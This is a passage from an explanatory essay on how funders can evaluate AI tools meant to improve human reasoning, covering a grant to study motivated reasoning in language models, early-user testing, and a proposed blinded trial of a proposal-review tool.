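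Basic research can help researchers build a benchmark later. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, awarded Aylin Caliskan $300,000 to study when and why language models show motivated reasoning, as Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Researchers can test for it without knowing the right answer, for example by describing the same flawed study twice with opposite results and checking whether the model criticises only one version.

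Working with early users is useful when people might not adopt a tool or might use it badly. For example, a developer can learn in a week that officials never open the page explaining the tool's uncertainty. But users who like a tool may still reason worse with it, so the funder needs some record of what they believed before using it.

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone involved in FLF's fellowship on AI for human reasoning wrote that several projects from 2025 were continuing, some with FLF's support, and that FLF had not decided whether to run more fellowships. It is encouraging that the projects are continuing, but this is weak evidence of impact, because an enthusiastic team and funder can keep a project going even if it has not improved anyone's decisions.

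FLF also hopes to use the tools from its competition to set its own strategy, and thinks good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. It could first test a tool by having its staff rate 40 proposals without help, then reconsider a random 20 with the tool and the other 20 without it, taking the same amount of time for each group. Reviewers who didn't know which proposals had involved the tool would then look for important facts that the staff had missed. This would show whether the tool had helped the staff notice more than extra time alone, though it wouldn't prove that FLF had chosen the best projects.
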